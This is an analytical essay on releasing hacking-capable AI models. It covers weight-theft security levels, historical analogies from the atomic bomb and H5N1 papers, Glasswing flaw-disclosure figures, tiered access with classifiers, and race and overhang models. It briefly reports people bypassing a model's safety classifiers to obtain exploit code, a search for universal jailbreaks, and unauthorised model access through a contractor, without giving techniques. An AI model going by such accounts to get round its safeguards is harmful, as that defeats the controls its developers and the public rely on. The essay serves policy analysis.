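Theft could reduce the wait to almost nothing. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND described 38 ways to steal a model and defined five levels of security, according to the attackers each level would probably stop:

| Level | Attackers | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
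| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

The study recommends keeping few copies of the weights, limiting how many people can access them, and hiring outside experts to try to steal them. It describes the fifth level as "currently not possible" and predicts that companies will need help from national security agencies to reach it. That assessment was for 2024, and the problem has probably become harder since, because attackers also have better AI.

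Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework recommends the second security level for models that could greatly increase the harm from hacking, and the fourth for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets for the industry and don't measure the company's own security. Anthropic introduced a stricter security standard in May 2025, mainly to protect against criminals and other attackers without a state's resources. It said the standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company.

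One of Anthropic's measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This can slow a thief considerably because a frontier model's weights are so large. The version of Kimi K3 that Tom's Hardware describes, for example, takes up about 1.56 terabytes. Copying it at one megabyte a second would take 18 days, during which the security team might notice the theft.

*Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic still wasn't satisfied with its protection against theft when it delayed its next training run in November 2026, though the company said no incident had prompted the delay. Building the protection first makes sense because a developer can't secure a model that someone has already stolen.

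If a leading intelligence service can steal a model's weights, withholding the model mostly keeps it from everyone else. The service would have little reason to publish something so useful, so criminals might still have to wait for a comparable open model. A major state might therefore get the capability almost immediately, while an ordinary criminal might wait most of a year.

### The atomic bomb

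In 1945 the United States tried to keep a much more dangerous capability, the atomic bomb, to itself, and historians have been able to study what the Soviet Union knew. On 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, an official history by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics of the bomb and described the main methods of producing uranium-235 and plutonium. It left out how to build the weapon, including implosion, the technique of compressing plutonium with explosives that the Nagasaki bomb had used.

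Smyth wrote that citizens needed information to make wise decisions about such weapons. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, also wanted to draw a clear line between what its scientists could discuss and what they had to keep secret. He thought the scientists and the press would reveal more without an official account.

Other countries learned from the report which methods had worked, and the government couldn't make that information secret again. The first edition mentioned that fission by-products could interfere with a reactor. A later edition omitted that sentence, but this only drew attention to the problem, because Soviet translators compared the two editions and restored it.

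The Soviet Union learned more from its spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave it a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet weapon was a close copy, tested on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved one to two years, so without it the test would have come in 1950 or 1951. Soviet scientists tested a better bomb of their own design in September 1951, which fits that estimate, although they might have finished it sooner if they hadn't been copying the American one.

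Besides obtaining secrets, the Soviet project had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. Its physicists thought the uranium they took from Germany after the war had saved them about a year. Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952, even though many of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

A rival that learns an AI developer's methods is in a similar position, since it still needs chips, data and skilled staff. But a rival that steals a model's weights can use the model as soon as it has enough computers to run it, so stolen weights are closer to a finished bomb than to a blueprint. The four years between the first American test and the first Soviet one are therefore a poor guide to how long a developer could keep a capability to itself after its weights were stolen.

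The Americans also misjudged how long the Soviet Union would take to build a bomb. Groves thought it might take up to 20 years, while his civilian colleagues Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted in 1944 that it would take three or four. The US government had been watching for a Soviet test for four years, but three weeks after it happened, a Central Intelligence Agency report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

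### Four months, two years or unknown

Adding time to the earlier calculation for controlled release shows how much the wait matters. Attackers again do 100 units of harm if defenders are unprepared and 50 if they are ready, and a release today again has a 10 per cent chance of failing at once. Suppose that defenders need six months with the capability to get ready, that a shorter time reduces the harm in proportion, and that six months of work on the safeguards would cut the chance of failure to 2 per cent. These invented numbers give the following expected harm:

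| When others get the capability | Release to defenders now | Improve safeguards first |
|---|---|---|
| In four months | 70 | 100 |
| In two years | 55 | 51 |

If the developer has a four-month lead, it should start the controlled release at once. Defenders will be only two-thirds ready when attackers catch up, but they won't have started if the developer waits to perfect its safeguards. With a two-year lead, the developer can spend six months improving its safeguards and still give defenders the full six months they need, so the delay is worthwhile. It could use some of the remaining time to reconsider whether to release the model at all, or to seek an agreement with its rivals.

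When a developer doesn't know how long the wait will be, it has to compare the loss from releasing too early, which is 4 units in this example, with the loss from releasing too late, which is 30. If the wait is either four months or two years, releasing now is better whenever the chance of four months is above about 12 per cent, so it can be the right choice even if the developer thinks it will probably have two years.

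That conclusion depends on how good the safeguards already are. If a release today had a 30 per cent chance of failing instead of 10, the developer should release now only if the chance of a four-month wait exceeded about 38 per cent.

A developer may not be able to avoid the guess by watching its rivals and releasing only when they get close. Defenders need their six months before rivals have the capability, and the first visible sign may be a finished model, as it was with the Soviet bomb. For a capability like that of Mythos Preview, the evidence from 2026 is much closer to the four-month case than to the two-year one. Even on the longest count, from February to November, an open model of similar general ability took about nine months to appear.

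## Whether early access helps defenders more than attackers

A lead of a few months over careless rivals is useful only if defenders can use it. A model that finds a flaw for a software company can find the same flaw for a criminal, so early access makes sense only where it helps defenders more than attackers.

### When knowledge favours defence

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined this problem for published research after the debate over releasing GPT-2. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have got it some other way. It therefore most helps people skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a Goldilocks zone. Publishing a software flaw does little for a good intelligence service, which can find flaws itself, and until recently it did little for amateurs,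 who could not do much with a technical description. A model that also writes the attack code brings amateurs into the zone.

Defenders benefit if the knowledge is new to them and they have an effective remedy that they can spread cheaply. Software usually meets these conditions because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks, building by building. Knowledge of how to enrich uranium favors attackers even more, since it helps a country build bombs but not shelters.

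Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that their field resembled software security. Many misuses of AI exploit social habits. Criminals have faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, and nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. A hacking model is a partial exception because it targets software, which can be patched. But while programmers can patch flaws quickly when they are reported a few at a time, a model that finds thousands at once can leave them with far more than they can fix in weeks.

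They also reject the common excuse for publishing that someone else soon will. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A developer could pass this test by giving a hacking model to vetted defenders first, since it would presumably want its rivals to do the same, but not by publishing the weights just because another developer was about to.

### The bird flu papers

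Biologists faced a harder version of this choice in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had separately made viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60 per cent of those with confirmed infections had died. The teams wanted to publish their work in *Science* and *Nature*.

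That December, a US biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the conclusions but leaving out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials could watch wild viruses for the same mutations. Critics thought this benefit was slow and uncertain, because even after a warning nobody could quickly vaccinate the world against a new flu. A hostile or careless laboratory could start work as soon as it had read the papers.

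The US government hoped to give the details only to scientists and officials who needed them, much as Anthropic later gave Mythos Preview only to chosen defenders. But there was no system for choosing these people or keeping what they learned confidential, and experts who met at the World Health Organization in February 2012 doubted that anyone could set one up quickly. They favoured full publication after a delay. In March, the advisory board considered revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously about Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 about Fouchier's. Both papers appeared by the end of June. Meanwhile, flu researchers paused this kind of experiment for about a year.

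A developer that hosts its own model avoids one of these difficulties, because it can let people use a capability without telling them how to build it. It still has to decide whom to trust. The software companies it warns can act within weeks, which gives it an advantage over the flu researchers.

### Coordinated disclosure

People who find a software flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and publish the details later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Anthropic explains that the convention is to wait 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. This gives programmers time to write the patch and users time to install it, and the deadline discourages companies from ignoring the report. Attackers can still use the published details against anyone who hasn't updated, and they can often work out the flaw from the patch alone.

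Controlled release gives defenders access to a capability before everyone else, much as private reporting tells a software maker about a flaw before the public. However, someone who reports a flaw knows which company has to fix it, whereas a model can find flaws in almost any software, including software whose makers have no access to the model. The person reporting a flaw also chooses when to publish it, but a model's developer can only guess how long defenders have before a careless rival catches up.

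### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with 11 other organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Cisco, JPMorganChase and Nvidia. On 2 June, it said it was expanding the project beyond the original 50 or so organisations to about 150 more in over 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and health care.

The partners found flaws quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. This figure comes from Anthropic's survey of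 a limited number of partners and includes flaws whether or not they were fixed.

The UK's AISI provided a more independent measure of the model's ability, reporting by 22 May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated multistep attacks. Since the simulated networks have no active defenders, the result applies more to poorly guarded networks than to those with a good security team.

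Fixing has been much slower, at least in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic has used its models to scan this software itself, and it publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted the count for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the one for November:

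| Date | Projects | Flaws reported | Known fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 281 | 1,596 | 97 |
| 2 November | 680 | 5,087 | 629 |

The maintainers thus made about 100 known fixes a month, just over 3 per cent of an average backlog of roughly 3,000 flaws. In May, Anthropic could reasonably say that most of the 90-day deadlines had yet to pass, but that no longer explains the November figures. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, about 60 per cent of those early flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later. Anthropic thinks it misses some fixes because projects don't always announce them, so the true rate is probably higher.

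Critics report fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records on 9 November, only 217 of them marked as fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported this as the result of the whole project. But the total is more than seven times the number of flaws Anthropic says it has disclosed to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. The records also appear to cover only Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code, not what partners did with their own software. The difference between 217 and 629 fixes is harder to explain, though both numbers are small.

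VulnCheck also found that attackers were known to have exploited only two of 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. Early warning may have worked, or attackers may have had little interest in these flaws. The finding also doesn't cover the thousands of flaws that remain unpublished.

Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they can't keep up. Incorrect reports add to their work. According to VulnCheck, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

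Companies can fix flaws in their own code much faster. Anthropic's Claude Security tool launched with Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker, publicly available model. Anthropic says customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times the number of known open-source fixes in seven months. The comparison is rough because these flaws may have been easier, but it suggests that staff who can change the code matter at least as much as the strongest model.

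### What a leak would cost

An example with invented numbers shows how the speed of repairs affects the choice. Suppose the world's software contains 1,000 flaws that a new model can find, and attackers will get an equally capable model from a careless rival in four months. Exposure is the sum, over the next twelve months, of the flaws still open in each month that attackers have such a model. Assume defenders start fixing flaws only when they have access to such a model themselves.

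If the developer withholds its model, attackers and defenders both start after four months. If defenders fix 25 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, 1,000 flaws are open in the first month of attacks, 750 in the second, and so on. Over eight months, these monthly counts add up to about 3,600. With early access, defenders have already reduced the 1,000 flaws to 316 when the attacks begin.

| | 25 per cent fixed a month | 5 per cent fixed a month |
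|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds the model | 3,600 | 6,730 |
| Early access stays controlled | 1,140 | 5,480 |
| Early access leaks after one month | 2,870 | 8,190 |

If defenders fix flaws quickly, early access is worthwhile even if the model is certain to leak after a month. When repairs are slow, such a leak makes early access worse than withholding the model, because attackers gain three extra months while almost every flaw is still open. With a leak, the two options are equal when defenders fix about 14 per cent of flaws a month. At the slower rate in the table, early access is still better if the chance of a leak is below about 46 per cent.

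By this measure, early access helps attackers more than defenders in the open-source projects Anthropic has scanned, because their known fixes come to only about 3 per cent a month. It probably favours defenders at companies such as Mozilla. An AI developer worried about leaks should therefore give access first to organisations that can repair their own software quickly, and add people who can write patches before it looks for more flaws elsewhere.

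The example treats all flaws as equally dangerous. Defenders who fix the worst ones first would do better than it shows. But an attacker may need only one open flaw to get into a network, so halving the number of flaws may not halve the damage.

### Reporting flaws without sharing the model

The developer can keep the model private, search other people's software for flaws itself and report what it finds. The assumption that defenders can't start without access is then wrong. If the developer found all 1,000 flaws at once and reported them, exposure would be the same as with early access that stays controlled, and no partner could leak the model.

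More realistically, the developer might find only half the flaws, and defenders would start on the rest when the rival's model appears. Exposure would then be about 2,370 with fast repairs and 6,110 with slow ones, both much lower than if the developer withheld the model without telling anyone. Giving partners access would still be better if the chance of a leak after one month were below 71 per cent with fast repairs, or 23 per cent with slow ones.

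Anthropic already does this for open-source software alongside Glasswing. It checks a finding, tells the project's maintainers privately and gives them time to fix the flaw before publishing details (*About this dashboard*, 2026). Many maintainers still haven't fixed flaws they learned about without needing Mythos, so the slow repairs so far are evidence about this option as well as about early access.

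The developer also needs people to check its findings. By May, Anthropic's model had rated 6,202 suspected open-source flaws as high or critical. Outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had carefully checked 1,752 of these and found that about 91 per cent were real. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still unreported. Partners with access can do this checking themselves, and they know which parts of their systems matter most.

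Closed-source software is even harder for an AI developer to check from outside. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers such software only where Anthropic has permission to test it. An owner that refuses gets no reports, although it might accept access to the model and search for flaws itself. A developer that searches on everyone's behalf also builds up a long list of unrepaired flaws, which a thief might find more useful than the model.

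### The lattice cryptography disclosure

In November 2026, Anthropic published a security discovery about lattice-based cryptography but kept the models behind it private. Lattice-based cryptography protects data with mathematical problems that should be too hard even for quantum computers to solve. Governments and companies are adopting it because a large enough quantum computer could break much of today's encryption.

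Anthropic's statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduces, says that unreleased Claude models found a new method of attacking the mathematics behind two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The method is faster than earlier ones only when the keys are far longer than anyone uses. For real keys, it is much slower than existing attacks. It would require a quantum computer with at least 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum bits, which would take more atoms than the observable universe contains, three independent reviewers told NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). (Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR.)

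Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government, but did not say when in its statement. NPR reports that researchers in the field learned of the result after a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in mid-November, about two weeks before publication. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers, including the proofs. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of 21 researchers, published its own assessment the same day and agreed there was no practical danger. Several of its members had seen the findings in advance, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

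Part of the secret came out before the papers were published. On the Friday before publication, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that a major theoretical breakthrough was coming but would not endanger systems in use. On Sunday, an Anthropic engineer posted a link to the review group's website, and people began to speculate that modern encryption was about to fail. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic, including in boardrooms.

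This was a low-risk test of the method, because even a complete leak would not have endangered anyone's data. If the attack had been practical, hostile governments could have learned where to look from the same rumours, while defenders had nothing to install. Replacing an encryption standard worldwide takes years, so such a flaw would be closer to the master-key problem than to an ordinary bug. The review group recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems that can switch schemes quickly. Both measures would make future disclosures safer, provided companies adopt them before a flaw is found.

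Outside cryptographers could check the proofs without using Claude, but it was harder for them to judge what else the models can do or whether Anthropic withheld other results. The company said it was publishing the "most impactful" papers, which leaves open how many others it has.

### Different safeguards for different users

A developer that wants to sell a dangerous model widely can give most customers a restricted version and a few defenders a less restricted one. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it describes as the same underlying model. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations. When they detect a request about hacking, dangerous biology or copying the model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity restrictions for Glasswing partners using Mythos 5. It kept this division in September,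 releasing Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

OpenAI similarly divided access within a single model when it initially limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

With both arrangements, attackers who can get round the safeguards on the public version don't need to steal anything. Anthropic said outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, without finding one. But AISI had made progress towards one during brief testing before the launch. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such method, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect attackers before they do much damage.

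Strict classifiers also hinder defenders, because a programmer looking for a flaw to fix asks much the same questions as a criminal looking for one to exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. A small company that isn't in a trusted programme may therefore have access to the model's general skills but not the ones it needs to protect itself.

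### Whether control lasts

Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private online chat got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They had apparently not used it for cyberattacks, but they still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's systems.

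If every attacker had gained access on the first day, exposure in the example would be about 3,870 even with fast repairs, slightly more than if the model had been withheld. This incident was much smaller. The group could use the model but didn't have its weights, so Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it found out. A security executive told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if such a group could get in, China had already done so. That is a guess. His stronger point is that thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies.

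If each partner independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak is 22 per cent with 50 partners and 63 per cent with 200. The second figure is above the 46 per cent limit in the example with slow repairs. But more partners also fix more software, so expansion could still be worthwhile if the new partners work quickly.

Fable 5's suspension in June tested a different part of control, the developer's ability to withdraw a model. The US government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

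Anthropic disabled both models quickly, but this also deprived defenders of a legitimate tool. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, while Anthropic was still negotiating wider access for its Glasswing partners. The order did not cover other Anthropic models, so some partners could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, and all of them could keep repairing flaws they already knew about. In the example with fast repairs, losing one of the four months of preparation entirely would raise exposure from 1,140 to about 1,520.

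The pressure to sell a model may weaken control more gradually. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later, it launched Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now good enough. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work may have been almost finished by 2 June. Even so, the company judged its own safeguards and earned money from the launch. Anthropic said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, even if that meant blocking too many harmless requests.

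There are also good defensive reasons to widen access. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. In October, it replaced its two access programmes with a single three-level programme, CNA reports. Individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws can apply for the first level, which covers work such as analysing malicious software. The second, open only to organisations, adds authorised attacks on their own systems. The third has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group of testers of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic and the US government vet this group together. Matching access to the work people do limits the damage one dishonest user can do better than giving everyone the full model, though it also gives Anthropic more applicants to check.

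### Who lacks access

Giving early access to only a small group leaves out most defenders. Anthropic chose the organisations it added in June because a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic, and it estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This choice makes sense if the aim is to protect as many people as possible with few partners, but it favours firms that already have large security teams and excludes the local hospitals and small manufacturers that criminals may find easier to attack.

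Mosk's comparison of American firms with Chinese and Russian ones showed that the benefit of early access can also depend on which country a firm is from. The US government's role in vetting partners and its power to cut off foreign users may strengthen that pattern.

Outsiders benefit when a partner repairs software they use, since a patch to Firefox protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic acknowledges that patches often take a long time to be widely installed, and that models like Mythos make this delay more dangerous by cutting the time and cost of an attack. A hospital that can't interrupt its old equipment for an update may be less safe after a patch is released, because attackers can use the patch to find the flaw.

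## Whether a release speeds up the race

Early access helps defenders less if the release makes careless rivals hurry. In the earlier example with 1,000 flaws, attackers get an equally capable model from a careless rival after four months. If defenders fix 25 per cent of the remaining flaws each month, early access is better than withholding even when it brings the rival's model forward by three months. If they fix only 5 per cent a month, early access does more harm than good once it brings that model forward by about six weeks.

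### How rivals might react

A release proves that something can be done, so rivals can invest in it with less fear of failure. OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later, though it may have started work before September. Sales also pay for computing power, and a popular product draws investors to the whole industry. A government that sees a foreign company take the lead may give its own companies more help.

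A controlled release has only some of these effects. A few dozen partners bring in much less money than the general public, and competitors can't freely study the model. But rivals learn what is possible from the announcement alone, which can also alarm a government that has no access.

The same announcement could also slow the race by giving officials evidence to act on. Two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, so one company's release may have slowed another's. Prompt releases leave rivals less hidden progress to fear, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Any slowing effect has been modest so far. The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed a slower race in September 2026, but the first three all launched or announced new products in early October,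 according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

### The overhang argument

Some people think that going faster now makes the race safer later. Altman wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", meaning that AGI would come soon but the step from AGI to much more powerful systems would be slow. The reasons were that developers might find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and that there would be less of a compute overhang, or unused computing power.

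Suppose developers stop training more capable models for five years while chipmakers keep improving their chips. When the pause ends, developers can immediately train models with far more computing power than before, so capabilities jump towards the level they would have reached without the pause. Researchers and governments get less time with each new generation of models than if progress had been steady, and may be less prepared.

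A company that withholds finished models builds up unreleased capability, not unused hardware. If it improves its models every month but releases only one a year, the public gets a year's progress at once. The jump is smaller if rivals release similar models in the meantime. Altman's argument about hardware is a reason to develop AI quickly, not a reason to release it, because a company can use all its chips on models it never releases.

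In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives formulas for how much an overhang could matter. In his model, as in his study of racing companies, the takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. Computing power doubles every six months, and four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast. After a one-year pause at the start, the takeoff would therefore last about 11 months instead of 18, so the pause would delay its end by only about five months.

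Whether the pause makes people safer depends on what happens to safety research:

| One-year pause at the start | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Computing power stays fixed, safety research continues | 40% |
| Computing power grows, safety research continues | 52% |
| Computing power grows, safety research stops during the pause | 87% |

Gan took the first two figures from the AI Futures Project's scenario and fitted his model to them. The other two follow from his formulas. If safety research continues during the pause, the overhang cancels about a third of the pause's benefit. If safety research stops, the pause does harm, because the faster takeoff afterwards leaves less time for that research. The pause breaks even if safety research continues at about 37 per cent of its usual pace.

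*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people often don't say whether they think an overhang makes a pause harmful or only less helpful. In Gan's model, an overhang makes a pause harmful only if safety research falls below that break-even point.

A developer can also avoid the jump by keeping some of its new computing power out of capability research. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates that after a year's pause, a company could match its original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. It could use the rest for safety research or serving customers. A company in a close race would be tempted to use all of it to catch up, so this probably requires a rule that also binds its rivals.

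Growing computing power also makes an agreement to pause less stable. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Two years into a pause, it would need less than six months, so the leader would have less time to respond if the other country broke the agreement. In Gan's example, the two countries can sustain the pause for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These illustrative figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they suggest that a long pause needs either inspections that improve over time or limits on new chips.

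### Evidence from other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for a similar pattern in several hundred graphs of technological progress. It found no good example of a technology that stalled because of an outside event and then grew rapidly back to its old trend. The closest was the land speed record. The Second World War stopped progress in 1939, but in the meantime engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once cars began using jet engines in 1963, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it didn't quite return to the old trend.

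AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely, and that investors and skilled workers may leave a field during a long ban. Chipmakers might also improve AI chips more slowly if AI developers needed fewer of them. These are good reasons to doubt that progress would fully catch up after a long legal ban. They apply less to one company that pauses for six weeks, because its rivals keep buying chips and its staff expect to resume.

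It also matters whether a developer that resumes work catches up or just returns to its old rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* puts the likely outcome between the two but leaves open where. If ideas limit progress more than hardware does, extra chips will bring less catch-up, unless researchers also keep finding better methods during the pause.

### What OpenAI did about computing power

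In its 2023 post, OpenAI suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models. In February 2024, a year after Altman published his argument, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Critics objected that this would increase the supply of computing power, which he had worried about. In November 2025, he said OpenAI had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on data centres over eight years.

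The hope for a slow takeoff depends on computing power being scarce when AGI arrives, so that developers can't quickly scale AGI up or run huge numbers of copies. Building chips faster removes that limit even if OpenAI uses its chips as soon as it can, so it wouldn't be enough for Altman to reply that only idle chips create an overhang. OpenAI's conduct suggests that the argument had little influence on the company's plans, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

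The overhang argument is strongest against a pause that ends suddenly, after hardware has kept improving but safety research has not. It is weak if researchers make progress on safety during the pause and developers resume gradually. It also gives little support to releasing a dangerous model early, because a developer could reduce the shock of a later release by publishing test results and warning governments first.

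### A model of release timing

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to release an AI system. A system becomes better and safer with time, but the first firm to release gets the larger share of the market, which is 70 per cent in Qi's main example.

The model measures time in arbitrary units and quality on a scale from 0 to 1. A firm without a rival would wait until time 2.40, when quality is 0.91. With a rival, waiting that long is risky, because the rival could release just before and take most of the market. Each firm can foresee this, so the first release moves earlier, until releasing first is worth no more than releasing second. That happens at time 0.38, when quality is 0.32. The best release time for society is 2.64, slightly later than for a firm without a rival, because Qi also counts harm to the public.

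| | Release time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Competing firms | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| A firm without a rival | 2.40 | 0.91 |
| Best for society | 2.64 | 0.93 |

Qi recommends a minimum quality standard, which would stop either firm from gaining by releasing an unfinished system. He also claims that a compulsory waiting period would backfire, because firms would submit their systems for review earlier and couldn't improve them during the wait. His equations don't support this claim, because the wait reduces the leader's and the follower's payoffs in the same proportion and so doesn't affect when they choose to submit. They would submit systems of the same quality as before and release them later.

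Qi describes the paper as preliminary, and it has not been peer reviewed. Its assumption that a better system is always safer may suit a chatbot that gives wrong answers, but not a hacking system that becomes more dangerous as it improves. In Qi's model, a rival learns nothing from a release. Firms hurry because they fear being second, but once one has released, the other can wait until time 2.40. Real companies expect another contest over the next system, so they may still hurry after a rival's release. The model therefore helps explain hasty releases, but can't show whether a release speeds up a rival's research.

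### ChatGPT and Google

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had finished training the underlying model early that year, and customers could already pay for similar models, so rivals learned less from the launch about what AI could do than about how many people wanted to use it. According to Business Insider (2024), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, later said the sudden public interest had surprised the company.

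Google's management declared a "code red" and Pichai reassigned several teams to speed up AI development, according to a New York Times report cited in City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. The Decoder relayed a Bloomberg report that Google wanted to add generative AI within months to all its services with more than a billion users. Google launched a test version of its own chatbot on 6 February 2023, according to Fortune (2023), less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

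Google didn't build the technology in ten weeks. It had announced LaMDA, the language model behind its chatbot, in May 2021. Pichai said that without ChatGPT, Google would probably have launched a chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He added that at the time the product still had many problems and releasing it would have been risky, according to NDTV. ChatGPT therefore probably brought Google's launch forward by months rather than years and made the company accept more risk. (Pichai also had a reason to say that Google had been close.)

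The effect on investment may have lasted longer. In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, although it had backed the company since 2019. Someone would probably have released a popular chatbot before long, since Anthropic had finished one in 2022 but chose not to release it. But because the boom came earlier, companies started buying chips and hiring researchers sooner.

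OpenAI considered this danger before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. It asked expert forecasters how the release might accelerate the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model less would reduce the effect. OpenAI didn't wait. Qi writes that in December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" of his own after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important tests, and moved resources away from other planned products.

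### DeepSeek's R1 and the US reaction

DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent in a day, because investors feared that developers would need fewer of its chips. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

Some of what followed R1's release had been planned before it. OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January, but Altman had said three days before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away. On 21 January, the day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. They could not have negotiated it in a day. The Biden administration had also announced wider controls on chip exports the week before R1 came out.

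R1 had a clearer effect on OpenAI's products. Altman credited it with the company's decision to show users more of its models' reasoning. In April, the US government restricted sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules. R1 may have contributed to that decision, but officials had been considering such limits since before Trump took office.

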